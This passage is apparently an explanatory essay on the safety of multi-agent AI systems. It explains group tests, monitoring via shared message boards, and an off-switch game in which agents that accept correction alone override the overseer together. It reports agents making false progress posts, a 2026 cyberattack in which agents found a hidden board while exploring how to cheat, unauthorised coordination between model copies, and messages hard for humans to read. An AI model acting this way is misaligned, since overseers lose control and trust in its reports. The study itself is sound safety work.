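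Tests therefore have to cover the group as well as each agent. A simple group test would stop one agent in the middle of a task and record whether the others stop, wait or take over. Published group tests are rare. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the reports AI companies publish with new models contained only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. A test of one agent may reveal the same bad behaviour as a group test, but it cannot show how that behaviour would develop in a larger group.

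People can also follow the agents' messages, if these are readable. Google's *Swarm*, a preview feature of its Antigravity coding tool, runs a team of named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work. One board is much easier to watch than private messages, because ten agents can form 45 pairs, each with its own conversation. The names also help a reader trace a mistaken claim to the agent that made it.

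Someone who reads only the board will miss any reasoning, actions and messages that the agents do not post there. The posts can also be false, like the broken promises in Khatua and colleagues' coding tests. A verifier that inspects the code can catch a missing feature, but correct code does not prove that the agents stayed within their permissions while writing it.

Anderson warns that training agents under limits on tokens and turns pushes them to communicate efficiently, which may make their messages harder to interpret. One check is to have a separate program paraphrase every message before delivery. If the team then does much worse, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss, although a bad paraphrase could also hurt performance.

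### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A group of agents may resist correction even if each member would accept it when acting alone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for a model in which each agent can act immediately and override the overseer's switch, wait for the overseer to decide, or switch itself off. An agent is corrigible in this model if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

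An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to wait for an overseer's decision. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An overseer who knows the true value and never errs would allow the action only if it was worth 4, so waiting is worth 2 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues established this result for single agents in 2017.

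Real overseers make mistakes. In the model, an overseer allows an action worth u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more errors. With β = 1, the overseer allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

The agent waits if it is uncertain enough and the overseer is reliable enough. The limit is 0.5 when σ = 1 and β = 1.

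Agrawal and colleagues apply this to a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 for both. If both run, they share a budget and are together worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are their separate values. A single manager knows the true values but chooses with β = 1. Because 0.48 is below the limit, each agent would wait if the other were off.

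The table shows what the agents expect from each combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent acts, each agent expects more from acting than from waiting (−0.10 versus −0.18 for agent 1, and 0.10 versus 0.03 for agent 2). Both acting is the only pair of definite choices that neither agent would change on its own, even though both would expect more if both waited. Each acts because a manager with a choice might run only the other agent's campaign.

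The waiting rule gives the same answer for agent 1. If agent 2 acts, adding agent 1's campaign changes the result by 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Agent 1 acts because the expected change is above the limit, which is now 0.32/2 = 0.16. The expected gain is slightly smaller than when agent 1 was alone, but the uncertainty that favoured waiting has fallen much more.

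The failure depends on the manager's mistakes. If β were below about 0.42, agent 1 would no longer act in response to agent 2. At that value, the manager picks the better of two options that differ by 1 about 92% of the time, compared with 73% in the example. With a perfect manager, waiting is never worse in this model, because the manager can always choose whatever the agents would have done.

The agents' incentive to wait for the manager also depends on their power to override the switch. If the advertising system ran only campaigns that the manager had approved, the agents could not act on their own, and each would do best to wait, whatever the other did. This supports binding permissions, as long as the agents cannot remove them.

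For simplicity, the model also assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. Agrawal and colleagues note that letting agents talk or take turns could make the problem better or worse.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigible agents stay corrigible together if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the separate values. The other agent's value then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it cannot affect the choice. A bonus for acting together can break this guarantee. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 and the bonus is 0.15. Its expected contribution becomes 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so it stops waiting. An agent that expected 0.2 would still wait. Agrawal and colleagues call such failures the norm because they found them with several other ways of combining values.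 These calculations use assumed beliefs, so they do not show how often real agents would behave this way.

An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues offer it as an illustration outside their formal model, and the systems have different overseers. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. If a system thinks the other will act with probability p, and otherwise wait, it expects

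- 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p from acting
- 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p from waiting

Acting is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. The situation is stable if both sides wait or if both act, and which of these happens depends on what each side expects of the other. A shared record showing that both systems were awaiting approval could help keep p low, if both sides trusted it.

### Learning to defer to the wrong agent

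Training can also make agents too willing to follow one another. After its agents' 2026 cyberattack, OpenAI concluded that its sub-agent training had done this. A sub-agent receives both an orchestrator's instructions and a peer's suggestions as messages. If training rewards obedience but includes no messages that the agent should refuse, the agent may not learn to tell the two apart.

Public evidence for this explanation is limited. Anderson notes that it is not yet clear how much alignment training the models received, and that the agents probably found the hidden message board because they were already exploring how to cheat. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but Anthropic has not confirmed that it uses similar training. A better test would compare versions of one model trained with and without an orchestrator.

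Anderson warns that teaching agents to resist one another may tie them more closely to their current goals and make them harder to correct. A safe agent would need to refuse a peer's unauthorised order and still obey a supervisor who told it to stop.

Tomašev and colleagues describe how excessive obedience could let misunderstandings spread through a chain of agents. Each agent has a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that it carries out without scrutiny. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain because every request looks acceptable on its own. They propose that agents recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous in context, and then challenge it or ask a person. These questions would take up a supervisor's time, so agents could not ask about every small doubt.

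### When several organisations are involved

A supervisor can directly control only the agents that their own organisation governs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore divides deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. In open environments, the agents share no central authority.

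The report advises organisations to identify their tier, choose controls for its risks, and decide whether to deploy the system at all. They should then keep governing it and recognise which problems they cannot fix alone. The report makes no policy recommendations to governments, but it identifies who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can.

For task allocation, this means an insurer can run one allocator, keep one log and stop every agent itself. A shop in a marketplace can withdraw its own agent from a delivery, but it cannot stop the courier's agent unless the shared rules give it that right. Those rules would also have to specify who runs the allocator, who can read its log and who resolves disputes.

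Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating a task also involves assigning authority and responsibility. This matters especially in markets where agents act for different owners and may not know one another's objectives. An agent that needs help could use a sub-agent it knows well, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or hire one it doesn't know, each with different costs and risks. For high-stakes work, monitoring an AI agent may cost so much that a human worker is cheaper.

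They also call for stricter "liability firebreaks" on irreversible tasks. One such rule might require a company to accept liability before its agent could pass a task on. Suppose a shop's agent hires a courier's agent, which hires a drone operator's agent, and the drone drops the parcel. The shop knows whom to ask for compensation if the record of each handover names the company that accepted responsibility. With only the agents' account names, the shop may know which agent failed but be unable to find anyone who can pay.
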